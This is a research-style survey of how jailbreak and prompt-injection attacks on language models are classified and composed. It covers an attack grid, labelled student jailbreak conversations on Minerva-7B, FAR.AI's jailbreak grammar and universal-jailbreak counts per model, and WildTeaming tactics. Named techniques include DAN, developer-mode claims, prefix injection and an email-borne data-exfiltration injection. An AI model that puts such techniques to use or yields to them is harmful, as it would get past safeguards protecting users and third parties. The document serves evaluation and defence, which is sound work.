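Maggi and colleagues measured how far antivirus companies disagree in practice. They took 98,798 malware samples and compared the labels given by Microsoft, Antiy, Kaspersky and Avast. The names themselves didn't have to match. If two companies put the same samples together, the researchers counted this as consistent, whatever each company called the group. They distinguished two kinds of inconsistency:

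- In a weak inconsistency, one company splits a group that another keeps whole.
- In a strong inconsistency, the groups overlap in such a way that neither company's groups fit inside the other's.

A weak inconsistency is fairly harmless because a researcher can merge the smaller groups. Strong inconsistencies are much harder to repair, and the study found many of them. Even after the researchers ignored links between groups with less than 40% overlap, strong inconsistencies involved an average of 18 to 54 groups, depending on which two companies were compared. In one example, Microsoft divided 50 samples from a single Kaspersky group among eight of its own groups.

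The companies agreed slightly more on versions than on families, and more on families than on broad types such as "trojan". The researchers had expected the opposite. Removing detail therefore doesn't guarantee agreement, especially if the broad categories are vague. A record with precise questions about each step could be more repeatable than one broad label, although the malware study can't show this.

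The data are from 2010, but the problem persists. *ClarAVy* (2025), which presents a newer tool for labelling malware families, finds that existing tools still often make errors with aliases (different names for the same thing).

A sensible compromise is to let people record attacks in different levels of detail. CARO allows a product to report only the family if it can't identify the variant. Similarly, one analyst could record only the family of an AI attack while another adds the channels and wording. Their records would differ only slightly if they agreed on the techniques, dependencies and goal.

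### Stability against currency

Analysts also have to classify attacks quickly enough for the records to be useful. CARO's committee named individual viruses while there were fewer than 10,000. By the time Bontchev wrote his guide, there were probably close to 250,000 known malicious programs, and more than 5,000 new ones often appeared in a month. Antivirus companies could train staff to add detection for a new program fairly quickly, but classifying it correctly required detailed knowledge of thousands of others.

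A hasty classification can be hard to correct because, as Bontchev notes, the original name may already be in press releases and printed manuals by the time researchers find the mistake. Waiting for a full analysis avoids some mistakes, but leaves defenders without a shared name during the outbreak, when they need it most.

An attack record can reduce this conflict by keeping the identifier separate from the classification. An analyst could assign a number on the first day, fill in the entry channel and goal, and mark the other labels "unknown". Later corrections would create new versions of the record under the same number. If the attack turned out to duplicate an earlier one, its number could remain as a pointer to the earlier record.

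Splitting a category, as ATT&CK did with Defense Evasion, is harder. If maintainers later divided "translation" into separate techniques for using rare languages and for mixing several languages in a sentence, they would need the original text to reclassify old records. So they should keep that text in restricted storage even when they publish only the labels.

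## How far do crossed categories and multiple labels go?

A taxonomy can describe an attack more fully than a single label does without recording every step. It can sort attacks on two axes, so that an attack's place in a grid shows two things about it, or it can give each attack a label for each technique it uses. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, compared 44 taxonomies, standards and label schemes for jailbreaks and prompt injection, including examples of both approaches.

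### A grid of targets and techniques

A grid from May 2026 draws on 932 research papers about attacks on language models. It treats each attack as a pair A = (T, M), where T is the target and M is the technique. There are four targets:

- safety bypass, in which the model writes something it should refuse to write;
- system hijacking, in which the model takes an action for the attacker, such as calling a tool;
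- information exfiltration, in which the attacker obtains private data;
- service disruption, in which the attacker makes the system slow, expensive or unreliable.

The taxonomy defines each of the six techniques by the defence layer it gets past. It classifies an attack by which protection would stop it if that protection worked perfectly.

| Technique | Protection that would stop it |
|---|---|
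| Instructional | Always obeying the instruction with the most authority |
| Persuasion | Safety training that resists social manipulation |
| Obfuscation | Decoding every disguised form of a request |
| Cross-modal | Safety measures that work equally well on text, images and sound |
| Indirect injection | Keeping outside data separate from the instructions of the user and the system |
| Model internals | Protections built into the model's architecture |

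Crossing the four targets with the six techniques gives 24 cells. A more detailed tree of attacks ends in 507 categories called leaves, and each leaf belongs to one cell. The researchers found examples of 401 leaves in the papers and took the other 106 from threat models, which describe what an attacker might plausibly do.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, did most of the reading. For each paper, it listed the attacks by name, with a description, an example and a note on whether the attack was new. Merging duplicates reduced the 6,366 mentions to 2,521 distinct attack groups. The software then looked for a leaf with the same or a similar name. If it found none, Gemini compared the attack's description with the list of leaves and chose the one with the most similar mechanism.

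Gemini could also answer that no leaf fitted. The researchers reviewed the 161 groups left without a leaf and dropped them all, mostly because they were vague umbrella terms or out of scope. But papers had presented 41 of them as new, and about eight of those were borderline. An "unclassified" entry would have kept those eight available for comparison with later attacks.

GCG, the program that searches for a string to add to a request, has its leaf in a branch for methods of generating attacks, and its cell is safety bypass by obfuscation. The researchers acknowledge that GCG can also produce prompt injections, so the cell describes only its usual use. If a paper describes both the search method and the string it produces, Gemini extracts them as two entries.

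Obfuscation fits awkwardly too, since a GCG string usually contains no hidden message for a perfect decoder to find. Damianakis and Psounis also classify such strings as obfuscation, but they leave the search method out of their taxonomy. They add that GCG searches for a string that forces the model to begin by agreeing, which belongs to a different class in their taxonomy, so a single cell can hold only one of the two descriptions.

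### How consistent is the sorting?

Two experts reviewed 200 of the matches Gemini made from descriptions and judged 184 (92%) correct. Twelve of the 16 errors were in the right branch of the tree but on the wrong leaf. However, the accuracy figure depends on how strict the reviewer is. In a separate check of 115 attacks, one expert accepted 92% of the software's choices and the other only 72%.

In that second check, the experts worked independently. They chose the same leaf for 70.4% of the attacks and the same cell for 86.1%. Some agreement happens by luck, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa,

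κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.70 for leaves and 0.84 for cells. Two people choosing among 507 leaves will rarely agree by luck, so kappa for leaves is almost the same as the raw agreement. The figure for cells implies a chance agreement of about 13%, much more than the 4% that 24 equally popular cells would give, because attacks are concentrated in a few cells.

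The experts chose different leaves for 34 attacks. For 29 of them, one expert accepted the software's leaf and the other wanted a more specific one in the same branch. Such a disagreement is usually mild, as when one antivirus company splits a malware family that another keeps whole. The disagreements over the 16 attacks that ended up in different cells are more serious. For nine of these attacks, the experts agreed about the target but not the technique.

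Claude Opus 4.6 then classified the original 200 attacks again. It agreed with Gemini on the target for 94.5% of them, on the cell for 80.5% and on the leaf for 63.0%. Here too, most disagreements about cells concerned the technique, and the most common was between persuasion and obfuscation. Combined attacks might explain some of this, because if an attack disguises a persuasive message, one coder could reasonably choose obfuscation and another persuasion.

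A further check compared Gemini's lists with an expert's reading of 13 papers. Gemini found 76 of the 85 attacks that the papers described in enough detail, and everything it listed was a real attack. All nine it missed were lesser known, though the papers described some famous attacks at no greater length. This is worrying for a taxonomy meant to follow change, because new attacks are usually little known at first.

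### Changes, names and crowded leaves

The share of attack groups aimed at safety bypass fell from 92% to 74% over the period of the study, while the share aimed at hijacking systems and their tools rose from 5% to 16%. The grid already had a row for hijacking, so it could show this shift without new rows. The early figures are less certain because the trend data include 45 papers from 2023, compared with 259 from the first months of 2026. Published papers also reflect what researchers choose to study as well as what attackers do.

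Attack names also vary widely in the same data, where GCG appears in 376 papers under 29 different names. Linking all of an attack's names to one leaf with a fixed identifier solves this problem for well-known attacks.

However, 60 of the 507 leaves are overly broad catch-alls, each containing at least ten distinct techniques. The leaf for altered images has 126 attacks, and the one for GCG has 67. The researchers suggest dividing the image leaf into gradient-based changes, images made with diffusion models, adversarial patches and typographic tricks. The new leaves would stay in the same cell, so the split wouldn't affect comparisons between cells.

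The dataset also has a field for the paper that first presented an attack, which is a limited form of lineage. In a check of 100 entries, 72 were correct, 14 were ambiguous and 14 were wrong. Many of the wrong ones credited the first academic paper about an attack that had started in an online community. Even a correct entry gives only where the attack first appeared, not the earlier attacks it was built from.

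### Which cells do benchmarks cover?

According to MLCommons (2026), many jailbreak benchmarks choose their attacks without a formal taxonomy, so nobody can check their claims about coverage. The grid makes such checks possible. The researchers read the documentation of three major benchmarks and marked the cells each one tests.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Cells covered |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Jailbreaks | Safety bypass by obfuscation and persuasion; a few instructional and cross-modal attacks |
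| InjecAgent | Prompt injection against agents with tools | System hijacking and information exfiltration, both by indirect injection |
| AgentDojo | Prompt injection in simulated workplaces and other settings | The same two as InjecAgent |

Together, the three main benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells, or four without the cells that HarmBench tests only lightly. Three more jailbreak benchmarks added none. In the researchers' own mapping, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells and only HarmBench is separate, although the researchers describe all three as having no overlap.

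No benchmark covers any cell for service disruption or model internals. OverThink, a disruption attack, makes a model produce up to 46 times as much reasoning text but leaves the final answer correct, so a benchmark that checks only answers would record no harm. Adding prompts to an existing benchmark wouldn't be enough to detect it, because testers would also have to measure cost and response time.

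The figure of six in 24 gives every cell equal weight. About 80% of the leaves are in covered cells, because most published attacks are jailbreaks. The cell count is better for finding kinds of attack that nobody tests, while the leaf count better reflects published research. Neither measures how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. A covered cell may also contain many leaves that no benchmark tests, since five attack methods were enough to count as full coverage.

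### Where do combined attacks go?

Only two of the 507 leaves are for composites, one for hybrid jailbreaks and one for injections with a composite payload. All other composites have to go under one of their parts. The effect is visible in the five cells that have no leaves:

| Empty cell | The researchers' explanation |
|---|---|
| Safety bypass by indirect injection | The attack must defeat two defences |
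| Information exfiltration by cross-modal attack | The attack must defeat two defences |
| Information exfiltration by indirect injection | A gap in the papers collected |
| Service disruption by cross-modal attack | A gap in the papers, or attacks filed in neighbouring cells |
| System hijacking by model internals | A gap in the papers; few attackers have the access needed |

The first explanation conflicts with how the grid defines a technique. If an attack has to defeat two defences, perfecting either one would stop it, so by the grid's own rule it belongs in two columns. For example, an instruction on a web page might use persuasion to make a model write forbidden content. It has to get past both the separation of data from instructions and the safety training, but it can go in only one cell of the grid. The researchers say that such attacks typically combine two techniques, so the empty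 cell doesn't mean they are rare.

Four of the five empty cells are in the columns for indirect injection and cross-modal attacks. These columns mostly describe how an attack reaches the model, while persuasion and obfuscation describe what the text does once it arrives. An attack can easily combine a delivery method with either technique. Damianakis and Psounis make the related criticism that the grid mixes delivery into its main axis.

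The third empty cell is the strangest, because both InjecAgent and AgentDojo test it. InjecAgent alone combines 32 data-stealing instructions with 17 ordinary user tasks to make 544 tests. A real example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email, without the victim clicking on anything.

These attacks are probably in the taxonomy, but under system hijacking. An agent that forwards private messages has both acted for the attacker and leaked information. Each attack can have only one target, though, and the software put 96% of the indirect-injection entries under system hijacking. A team worried about leaks might look through the information exfiltration row and find no injection attacks to test. The researchers recommend that benchmark designers choose a cell and then take attacks from its leaves, which they can't do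 if the cell has none.

Attacks in the same cell can also differ in ways the categories don't show. Damianakis and Psounis labelled the wording of the same two benchmarks with a scheme that allows several labels per attack. They found social engineering in 89% of AgentDojo's 36 templates and in none of InjecAgent's 105. Although both benchmarks occupy the same cells, a model that resists the InjecAgent attacks might therefore still fail against a message that pretends to come from the user.

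Letting an attack occupy several columns would fix much of this. Six yes-or-no entries can represent 2⁶ − 1 = 63 combinations for each target without new categories.

### Giving a conversation several labels

*Guarding the Guardrails* uses multiple labels throughout. Its taxonomy divides seven families of jailbreak into 50 strategies according to how they influence the model. To collect examples, the researchers gave 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The students had nine tasks, including eliciting biased statements, dangerous information and a secret word.

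This produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, averaging about three adversarial prompts each. The researchers labelled every conversation by hand with all the techniques they found in it. Only 185 of the attacks (13.6%) succeeded.

| Family | Example | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Asking the model to play a character | 696 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Forbidding the model to refuse | 624 | 11.9% |
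| Cognitive overload | Burying the request in a long text | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Claiming that the request is urgent | 250 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Making each request slightly more harmful | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Using a less common language | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claiming that the model is in developer mode | 100 | 11.0% |

A conversation can count towards several rows, so the rows add up to far more than 1,364. Two groups fall outside the families. The 110 conversations with no technique had a success rate of 6.4%, and the 51 that relied on ready-made strings from automated searches had the highest rate, at 23.5%.

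"Data poisoning" here means something different from NIST's use of the term. The attacker adds false statements or bad examples that affect only the current conversation and leave the training data unchanged. A defender who combined the two sets of records without noticing the difference might check the training data for a problem that existed only in a chat.

Multiple labels are useful for DAN, a role-play prompt that users have rewritten many times. The researchers describe it as a mix of fictional framing and goal conflict. With both labels, a search for either technique will find it. An older scheme would have placed DAN in a small role-play family, which leaves out the prompt's attempt to make the model's instructions compete with each other.

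### Did the combinations work better?

DAN succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations, or 31.8%. The most successful pair of techniques, prefix injection (dictating how the answer begins) and objective juxtaposition (placing a harmful goal beside a legitimate one), succeeded in 6 of 20, or 30%. Both rates are more than twice the overall average, but the samples are very small. The 95% confidence intervals are about 16% to 53% for DAN and about 15% to 52% for the pair.

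Some techniques did equally well alone. Incremental poisoning, the gradual escalation in the table, succeeded in 12 of the 36 conversations that used no other technique, or 33%. Adding objective juxtaposition to prefix injection doesn't seem to have helped much either. Prefix injection succeeded 19 times in combined attacks, a rate of 31.1%, which implies about 61 conversations. Excluding the 20 that also used objective juxtaposition, 13 of about 41 succeeded, or 32%.

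The family counts show the same pattern. Successful and failed conversations both included techniques from an average of 1.9 families, excluding conversations with no technique or with ready-made strings. This comparison doesn't capture combinations within a family or adjust for task difficulty. On the easiest task, getting round an arbitrary rule in the system prompt, 48% of attacks succeeded, so any technique that students used often on that task would look unusually effective.

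A more basic limitation is that the labels apply to a whole conversation. Suppose a student tries a role-play, gets a refusal, and then succeeds with an encoded request. The conversation is labelled "role-play" and "encoding", just as it would be if the student had used both in one message. The labels therefore suggest that the role-play contributed to the success, when it may not have. Labelling each message separately would remove much of this confusion.

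### Can a model use the labels to detect attacks?

The researchers also tested whether their taxonomy helps GPT-5 recognise jailbreaks. They chose 91 successful conversations, leaving out attacks on the system prompt, where it is harder to tell whether the user means harm. GPT-5 read the user's messages and had to name a jailbreaking technique or answer "benign". It did this once with the taxonomy in its instructions and once without.

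GPT-5 recognised 60 of the 91 attacks (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with it. With the taxonomy, it recognised 13 attacks it had previously missed and missed 2 it had previously recognised. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time (exact test), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

However, all 91 conversations were attacks, so a detector that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. The taxonomy may only have made GPT-5 more likely to label any conversation an attack. In a service with 100,000 conversations a day, 100 of them attacks, the taxonomy would help catch about 12 more attacks at the rates in the experiment. If it also raised the false alarm rate by one percentage point, it would flag about 1,000 more innocent conversations. The researchers argue that missing an attack is worse than blocking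 a harmless prompt, but a company can't weigh the two without knowing the false alarm rate.

In a second test, GPT-5 had to identify the techniques that were about to make the model comply. With the taxonomy, its average recall, the share of the correct labels that it found, rose from 0.22 to 0.26 for families and from 0.14 to 0.20 at the next level of detail. It still missed about three-quarters of the family labels. Part of the gain could come from vocabulary, because without the taxonomy GPT-5 used its own terms, which the researchers had to translate into their categories.

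Other evidence suggests that models can label attacks much more reliably than this. Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to label 8,663 prompt injections with six classes and 34 techniques. The model had to quote the words that justified each label. They compared its labels with those of the first author on 300 records, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of labels that both the model and the person assigned, FP the number that only the model assigned, and FN the number that only the person assigned. The score was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. Some of the difference probably comes from the task, since finding a fake system message in a short text is easier than working out which parts of a conversation will influence a model. The first author also helped write the definitions, so an outsider might agree with the model less often.

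Their results also show that counting labels can overstate how much an attack combines. The typical template in their benchmark data has two classes and three techniques. But one of the six classes covers the instruction itself, including a plain command, and appears in 99.2% of the templates, so a template with two classes usually has an instruction plus one other kind of trick.

### Same labels, different attacks

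Neither the grid nor a set of labels records the order of an attack's parts, or which parts depend on which. For example, the grid's tree puts multi-turn attacks like Crescendo, which escalates over a conversation, in a branch for deceptive and psychological manipulation. Crescendo fits the label "incremental poisoning" in *Guarding the Guardrails*, and Damianakis and Psounis call it "commitment", a form of social engineering, spread over several turns. "Incremental poisoning" at least implies a gradual sequence, but none of the three classifications shows the steps or where a defender could have interrupted them.

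The number of ways that steps in an attack can depend on each other grows quickly with the number of steps. Two different steps can have three patterns of dependence: the first depends on the second, the second depends on the first, or neither depends on the other. Three steps have 19 possible patterns, and four have 219. An attack with four labels could match any of the 219, even if each label stands for only one step.

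A record that lists only an attack's techniques and channels may not show whether the attack needs all of them or just one, which can change what a defender should do. If an attacker hides an instruction in a document and the agent has to save it to memory before acting on it, blocking either step stops the attack. But if the attacker puts the instruction in both a document and an email, and either copy is enough, the defender has to block both.

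The order of messages in an attack is fairly easy to record. Damianakis and Psounis already label each turn separately, although they leave the structure of the conversation out of their taxonomy, and adding a message number to each label would preserve the sequence. Dependence between steps is harder to establish, because a transcript shows which message came first but not whether the attack needed both. To find out, testers would have to repeat the attack with one step removed, several times if the model's answers vary.

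## Can attacks be described by the parts they are built from?

To repeat an attack with one part removed, testers need to know how to put the remaining parts back together. They can get that information from a grammar, but not from a set of labels. A language's grammar has a finite vocabulary and rules for joining words that can produce far more sentences than anyone could list. Similarly, a grammar of attacks has a finite list of primitives and rules for which ones can appear together, how many times, and where.

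An analyst can use such a grammar to break a known attack into its primitives and record them, and a tester can use it to combine primitives into attacks that nobody has tried. NIST's categories support only the first use, because the word "jailbreak" describes an attack but not how to construct one.

### FAR.AI's grammar

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, published a grammar of this kind in July 2026 as part of *AI Security Leaderboard*. Its vocabulary has 67 primitives of four kinds.

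| Kind of primitive | Number | What it does | How many per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request | Exactly one |
| Augmentation | 21 | Supports the request without containing it | Any number |
| Transform | 17 | Changes the form of the text, for instance by encoding it or turning it into an image | At most one |
| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed message after the model's first answer | At most one |

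In one core strategy, the attacker shows the model a made-up technical document with a gap where the harmful request belongs. The attacker could also add a persona, encode the result, and follow up by asking for more detail. In this grammar, a persona and an encoding alone don't form an attack because neither contains a harmful request, a rule that a set of labels can't express.

Each primitive also acts on one or more layers of the input: the system prompt, the earlier messages in the conversation, the user's main prompt, the tools (their definitions and the results they return), and any follow-up messages. Defenders can use a record of these layers to see which ones a filter would have to check. In the tests, however, the researchers sent each attack as a single user message plus any follow-ups, so it is unclear how thoroughly they tested the system prompt and the tools.

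A tester goes from the vocabulary to a finished attack in three steps:

1. Choose the primitives, following the rules in the table. The result is a composite.
2. Fix the wording and settings of each one. The result is a variant.
3. Write out everything the model will receive, layer by layer.

FAR.AI took most of its primitives from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and developed a few itself. It usually rewrote them, because providers tend to block the exact text of well-known prompts. A primitive in the vocabulary is therefore defined by its mechanism, and its exact wording can differ between variants.

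### How many attacks can it produce?

Ignoring the settings, the number of possible composites is

23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 ≈ 6.1 billion.

An attack has one of 23 core strategies. Each of the 21 augmentations can be present or absent, which gives 2²¹ possible sets. The attack can also have any of the 17 transforms or none, and any of the six follow-ups or none.

The grammar has further rules that exclude the combinations that make no sense. FAR.AI puts the number of valid variants at over 10⁸, and elsewhere at hundreds of millions. If there are fewer than a billion, these rules exclude more than five-sixths of the 6.1 billion combinations.

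Even the valid total is a poor estimate of how many attacks people would plausibly use. Half of all possible sets of augmentations contain 11 or more, and few people would use that many in one prompt. With at most three augmentations, the 6.1 billion falls to about 4.5 million.

### Testing a sample

Nobody can test hundreds of millions of variants, so the researchers tested 1,500. They drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. Both pools covered the 23 core strategies about evenly.

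The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The researchers called a variant a "universal" jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain, or 54 of the 72. (The report also gives the threshold as "greater than" 75%, which would make it 55.)

Testing every variant on every request would have taken 1,500 × 360 × 4 = 2.16 million attempts for four models. The researchers used a funnel instead:

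1. Try each variant on eight requests per domain, and keep it for that model and domain if at least four succeed.
2. Try the survivors on 24 different requests from the domain, and keep those that succeed on at least 12.
3. Try the remaining variants on all 72 requests, and apply the 75% threshold.

The first stage needs 240,000 attempts, a ninth of the full number, and discards few effective variants. If requests are independent, a variant with a true success rate of 75% has about a 97% chance of passing this stage. A variant with a true rate of 25% has about an 11% chance of passing, but it would almost certainly fail later.

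| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert had half as many tries as the random search but found about 6 times as many universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and about 13 times as many on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's success rate was therefore about 12 times as high on Grok and 26 times as high on Gemini. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. A grammar can therefore produce working attacks without human judgement, but most of what it produces is poor.

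The zeros support the claim that universal jailbreaks of this type are rare on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but they can't rule them out. When none of n random tries succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 tries that is 0.3%, or 300,000 out of 100 million variants. FAR.AI acknowledges this limit in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes the results as "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

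The results also date from July 2026, and providers have released newer models since. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for some of them, including 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon on chemical misuse and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both in November 2026. These figures are the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards, so they aren't comparable with FAR.AI's counts. A rate of 5.7% could mean that about one attack in 18 always works, or that every attack works occasionally. Only the first case would give an attacker a reusable jailbreak, and distinguishing the two requires a record of which variant produced each success.

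### How evaluation errors affect the counts

Human reviewers couldn't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so GPT-5.4-mini scored each one from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 0.75 on both compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on harmful content.

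The researchers checked this method on 600 answers that they had labelled by hand. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, and missed 23.6% of the real successes. These errors have a large effect on the 75% threshold. If a variant truly works on a share p of the requests, the share that the evaluator counts is, on average,

0.764p + 0.023(1 − p).

For this to reach 75%, p has to be about 98%. At these error rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of the requests would usually miss the threshold. FAR.AI says its evaluation may have missed some jailbreaks, and this calculation suggests that the undercount could be substantial.

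The problem is worst in biology, where the evaluator missed a third of the successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%, below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. This may partly explain why the random search found no universal jailbreaks for biology on any of the four models. But the expert's variants included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, an earlier model, so the threshold could be met.

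Filters could also explain the zeros in the table. When the researchers sent the biological requests without a jailbreak, the providers' systems rejected at least 80% of them on every model before the model wrote anything. For Claude Fable 5, the rejection rate was 100% in all five domains. The zeros therefore measure the model and its filters together, and the model might do worse alone.

The error rates are uncertain. The researchers reviewed the 84 answers on which the evaluator and the human label disagreed and changed 18 of the labels, which raised agreement from 86% to 89%. However, reviewing disagreements can only raise agreement, because it misses cases where the evaluator and the person made the same mistake.

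The miss rate also comes entirely from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sample included 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but after the review none of them counted as a real jailbreak, so the evaluator had none to miss. The sample had no answers from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI argues that the errors don't affect comparisons between models, but the evidence for this is weak for the strongest models.

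### What does each part contribute?

A grammar makes it possible to estimate how much each primitive helps. FAR.AI calculated the "marginal lift" of a primitive m, which is

lift(m) = (success rate of variants with m) − (success rate of variants without m).

It used the random variants for this because their parts vary independently. If an expert always paired a certain persona with a certain encoding, nobody could tell from the expert's variants which of the two caused the success.

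The five primitives that the expert favoured most relative to the random search all had a positive lift. Five that appeared only in the random variants helped little or not at all, or made the attacks weaker. This suggests that much of the expert's advantage came from leaving out useless parts. Some primitives helped on both susceptible models and across domains, while others helped in some cases and hurt in others.

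Lift is an average, so it can hide the combinations that matter most. If an augmentation raises the success rate by 10 percentage points with half of the core strategies and lowers it by 10 with the other half, its lift is zero, and a tester who relied on lift would drop it from the vocabulary. This is a realistic concern because Bugnot and colleagues found that interference between techniques is common.

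Measuring pairs directly would need much more data, because 23 core strategies and 17 transforms can be paired in 391 ways. With 1,000 random variants, each pair appears fewer than three times on average, which is far too few for a reliable success rate. The sample is large enough to rank single primitives, but not to show which ones reinforce each other.

The researchers also compared the average success rates of the two pools across ten combinations of model and domain, using Grok and Gemini. The rankings were almost the same (a rank correlation of 0.93). They conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points as the random search, only more effectively. But both pools used the same 67 primitives, so the comparison couldn't have revealed a weakness that can only be exploited with a primitive outside that set.

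Outsiders can't easily use the lifts to choose defences, because the public report replaces the names of many primitives with numbers to avoid helping attackers. Governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request the full version.

### Counting attacks that share parts

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the organisation's press release, reports a total of 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 across the two pools. "Distinct" here means that no two have exactly the same parts and settings. Many of the 448 probably still resemble each other, because the expert deliberately reused successful primitives across core strategies.

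The grammar offers a way to measure this. If P(u) and P(v) are the sets of primitives in two attacks, leaving out any that every candidate contains, their overlap is

ρ = |P(u) ∩ P(v)| / |P(u) ∪ P(v)|,

the number of primitives they share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose two attacks use the same core strategy, persona and claim of authority, but one also has an encoding and the other a follow-up. They share three primitives out of five, so their overlap is 0.6.

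FAR.AI uses the overlaps to estimate how many really different jailbreaks a set contains. For n equally successful jailbreaks in which every pair has overlap ρ, its formula simplifies to

n² / (n + n(n − 1)ρ).

Ten jailbreaks count as ten distinct attacks if they have no parts in common, but as only about 1.8 if every pair has an overlap of 0.5.

The correction helps explain why FAR.AI's cost figures differ so much. According to the announcement, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain cost $24 to find. The report's more elaborate estimate is $206. The lower figure is probably total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, a method the report also uses. The higher figure adjusts for near-duplicates and assumes an attacker who tries each variant on eight requests, then confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. Both methods rank the models in the same order.

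This overlap is easier to interpret than text similarity, which Gasmi and colleagues used to remove duplicate prompts. A prompt that has only been translated may look very different from the original, but its list of parts differs by one entry. The measure is still crude because it gives every primitive the same weight, so changing a minor stylistic detail reduces the overlap as much as changing the core strategy does.

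### Collecting the parts from users

FAR.AI's researchers chose their vocabulary, whereas *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes an earlier attempt to extract one from two large collections of real chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The WildTeaming researchers took the single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that got a harmful answer from a model with light safety training.

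They read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 techniques, which they called tactics. GPT-4 then separated the basic request in every prompt in the set from the tactics around it, matched those tactics to known ones, and defined new ones where none matched. It also had to quote the words that showed each tactic.

GPT-4 found 105,438 tactics, an average of about six per prompt. It sometimes gave the same tactic very different names, so the researchers combined tactics with similar definitions into 5,688 groups. One group covers adding a content warning before harmful material, and another covers disguising harm as humour.

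That is about 85 times the size of FAR.AI's vocabulary. The gap is partly due to the level of detail, since FAR.AI might treat a dozen styles of role-play as settings of one primitive. It also depends on the similarity threshold, which was 0.75. A lower threshold would merge more tactics and shrink the vocabulary.

The two collections seem to share only about 740 groups of tactics, or 29% of those from LMSYS-Chat-1M. LMSYS-Chat-1M had 2,526 groups and WildChat had 3,903, or 6,429 in total, but combining the collections gave only 5,688. Either each collection contained many tactics that the other lacked, or the grouping often split one tactic into several. Both explanations suggest that a third collection would probably have added many more groups, so by this grouping the list was far from complete.

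To build an attack, the program picks several tactics at random and has a language model use them to rewrite a harmful request. Two filters then remove results that have drifted off topic or become harmless. In one test, the filters reduced the average number of tries needed for a successful attack from 3.64 to 2.46.

This system has many tactics but almost no rules for combining them. The language model decides how to fit them together, so nothing guarantees that they all appear in the final prompt. Bugnot and colleagues later showed how often techniques disappear when a model rewrites a prompt. A tester who wants to know which tactic caused a success would first have to check which ones the final prompt contains.

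The researchers compared their method with PAIR, the program that revises one prompt in response to the target's answers. They used 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and the results for GPT-4 were:

| Measure | WildTeaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Requests with at least one success | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Average success at finding one to five different attacks in 30 tries | 60.1% | 44.9% |
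| Groups of tactics in the successful attacks | 39 | 29 |

Combining tactics made little difference to whether an attack could succeed at all. It helped much more in finding several different attacks that work, which is more useful to a defender looking for many weaknesses. But attacks counted as different if their texts were less than 0.75 similar, so some may use the same mechanism in other words.

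The researchers also used their method to create WildJailbreak, a training set of 262,000 requests and answers. It includes harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, so that a model doesn't learn to refuse every role-play or unusual format. In their experiments, models were most robust when trained on both direct requests and composed attacks. More data improved safety gradually without reducing the models' general abilities.

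### Writing an attack as an expression

*h4rm3l* (2024) takes the comparison with language more literally and proposes a formal language for composing jailbreaks. In such a language, each transformation can be a function that takes a text and returns a changed text. If T translates a text and E encodes one, then E(T(x)) translates the request x and then encodes the result, while T(E(x)) encodes it first.

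An expression therefore records the order of the parts, which neither a set of labels nor an overlap based on sets of primitives can do. It can also record settings. For example, T could take the target language as a second input, so that two variants of one attack differ only in that value.

Software can run an expression again and produce the same prompt if every function in it is deterministic. Encoding is deterministic, but paraphrasing by a language model usually isn't. If an expression includes a function that isn't deterministic, testers would also need to save the finished text.

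FAR.AI's grammar avoids most questions of order by allowing only one transform, on the grounds that chains of transforms tend to produce text the model can't read. Allowing two different transforms in sequence would add 17 × 16 = 272 choices to the existing 18, making the number of combinations about sixteen times larger. The one-transform limit saves a lot of testing, but it may become less suitable as models improve. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger models can decode ciphers that defeat weaker ones, so chains that are unreadable today might work on a later model.

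### Are new attacks made of old parts?

A fixed vocabulary is most useful if attackers mainly rearrange techniques that defenders already know. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) hypothesizes that new jailbreaks are largely recombinations of skills found in earlier ones. If so, training a model on many combinations of known skills also prepares it for many future jailbreaks.
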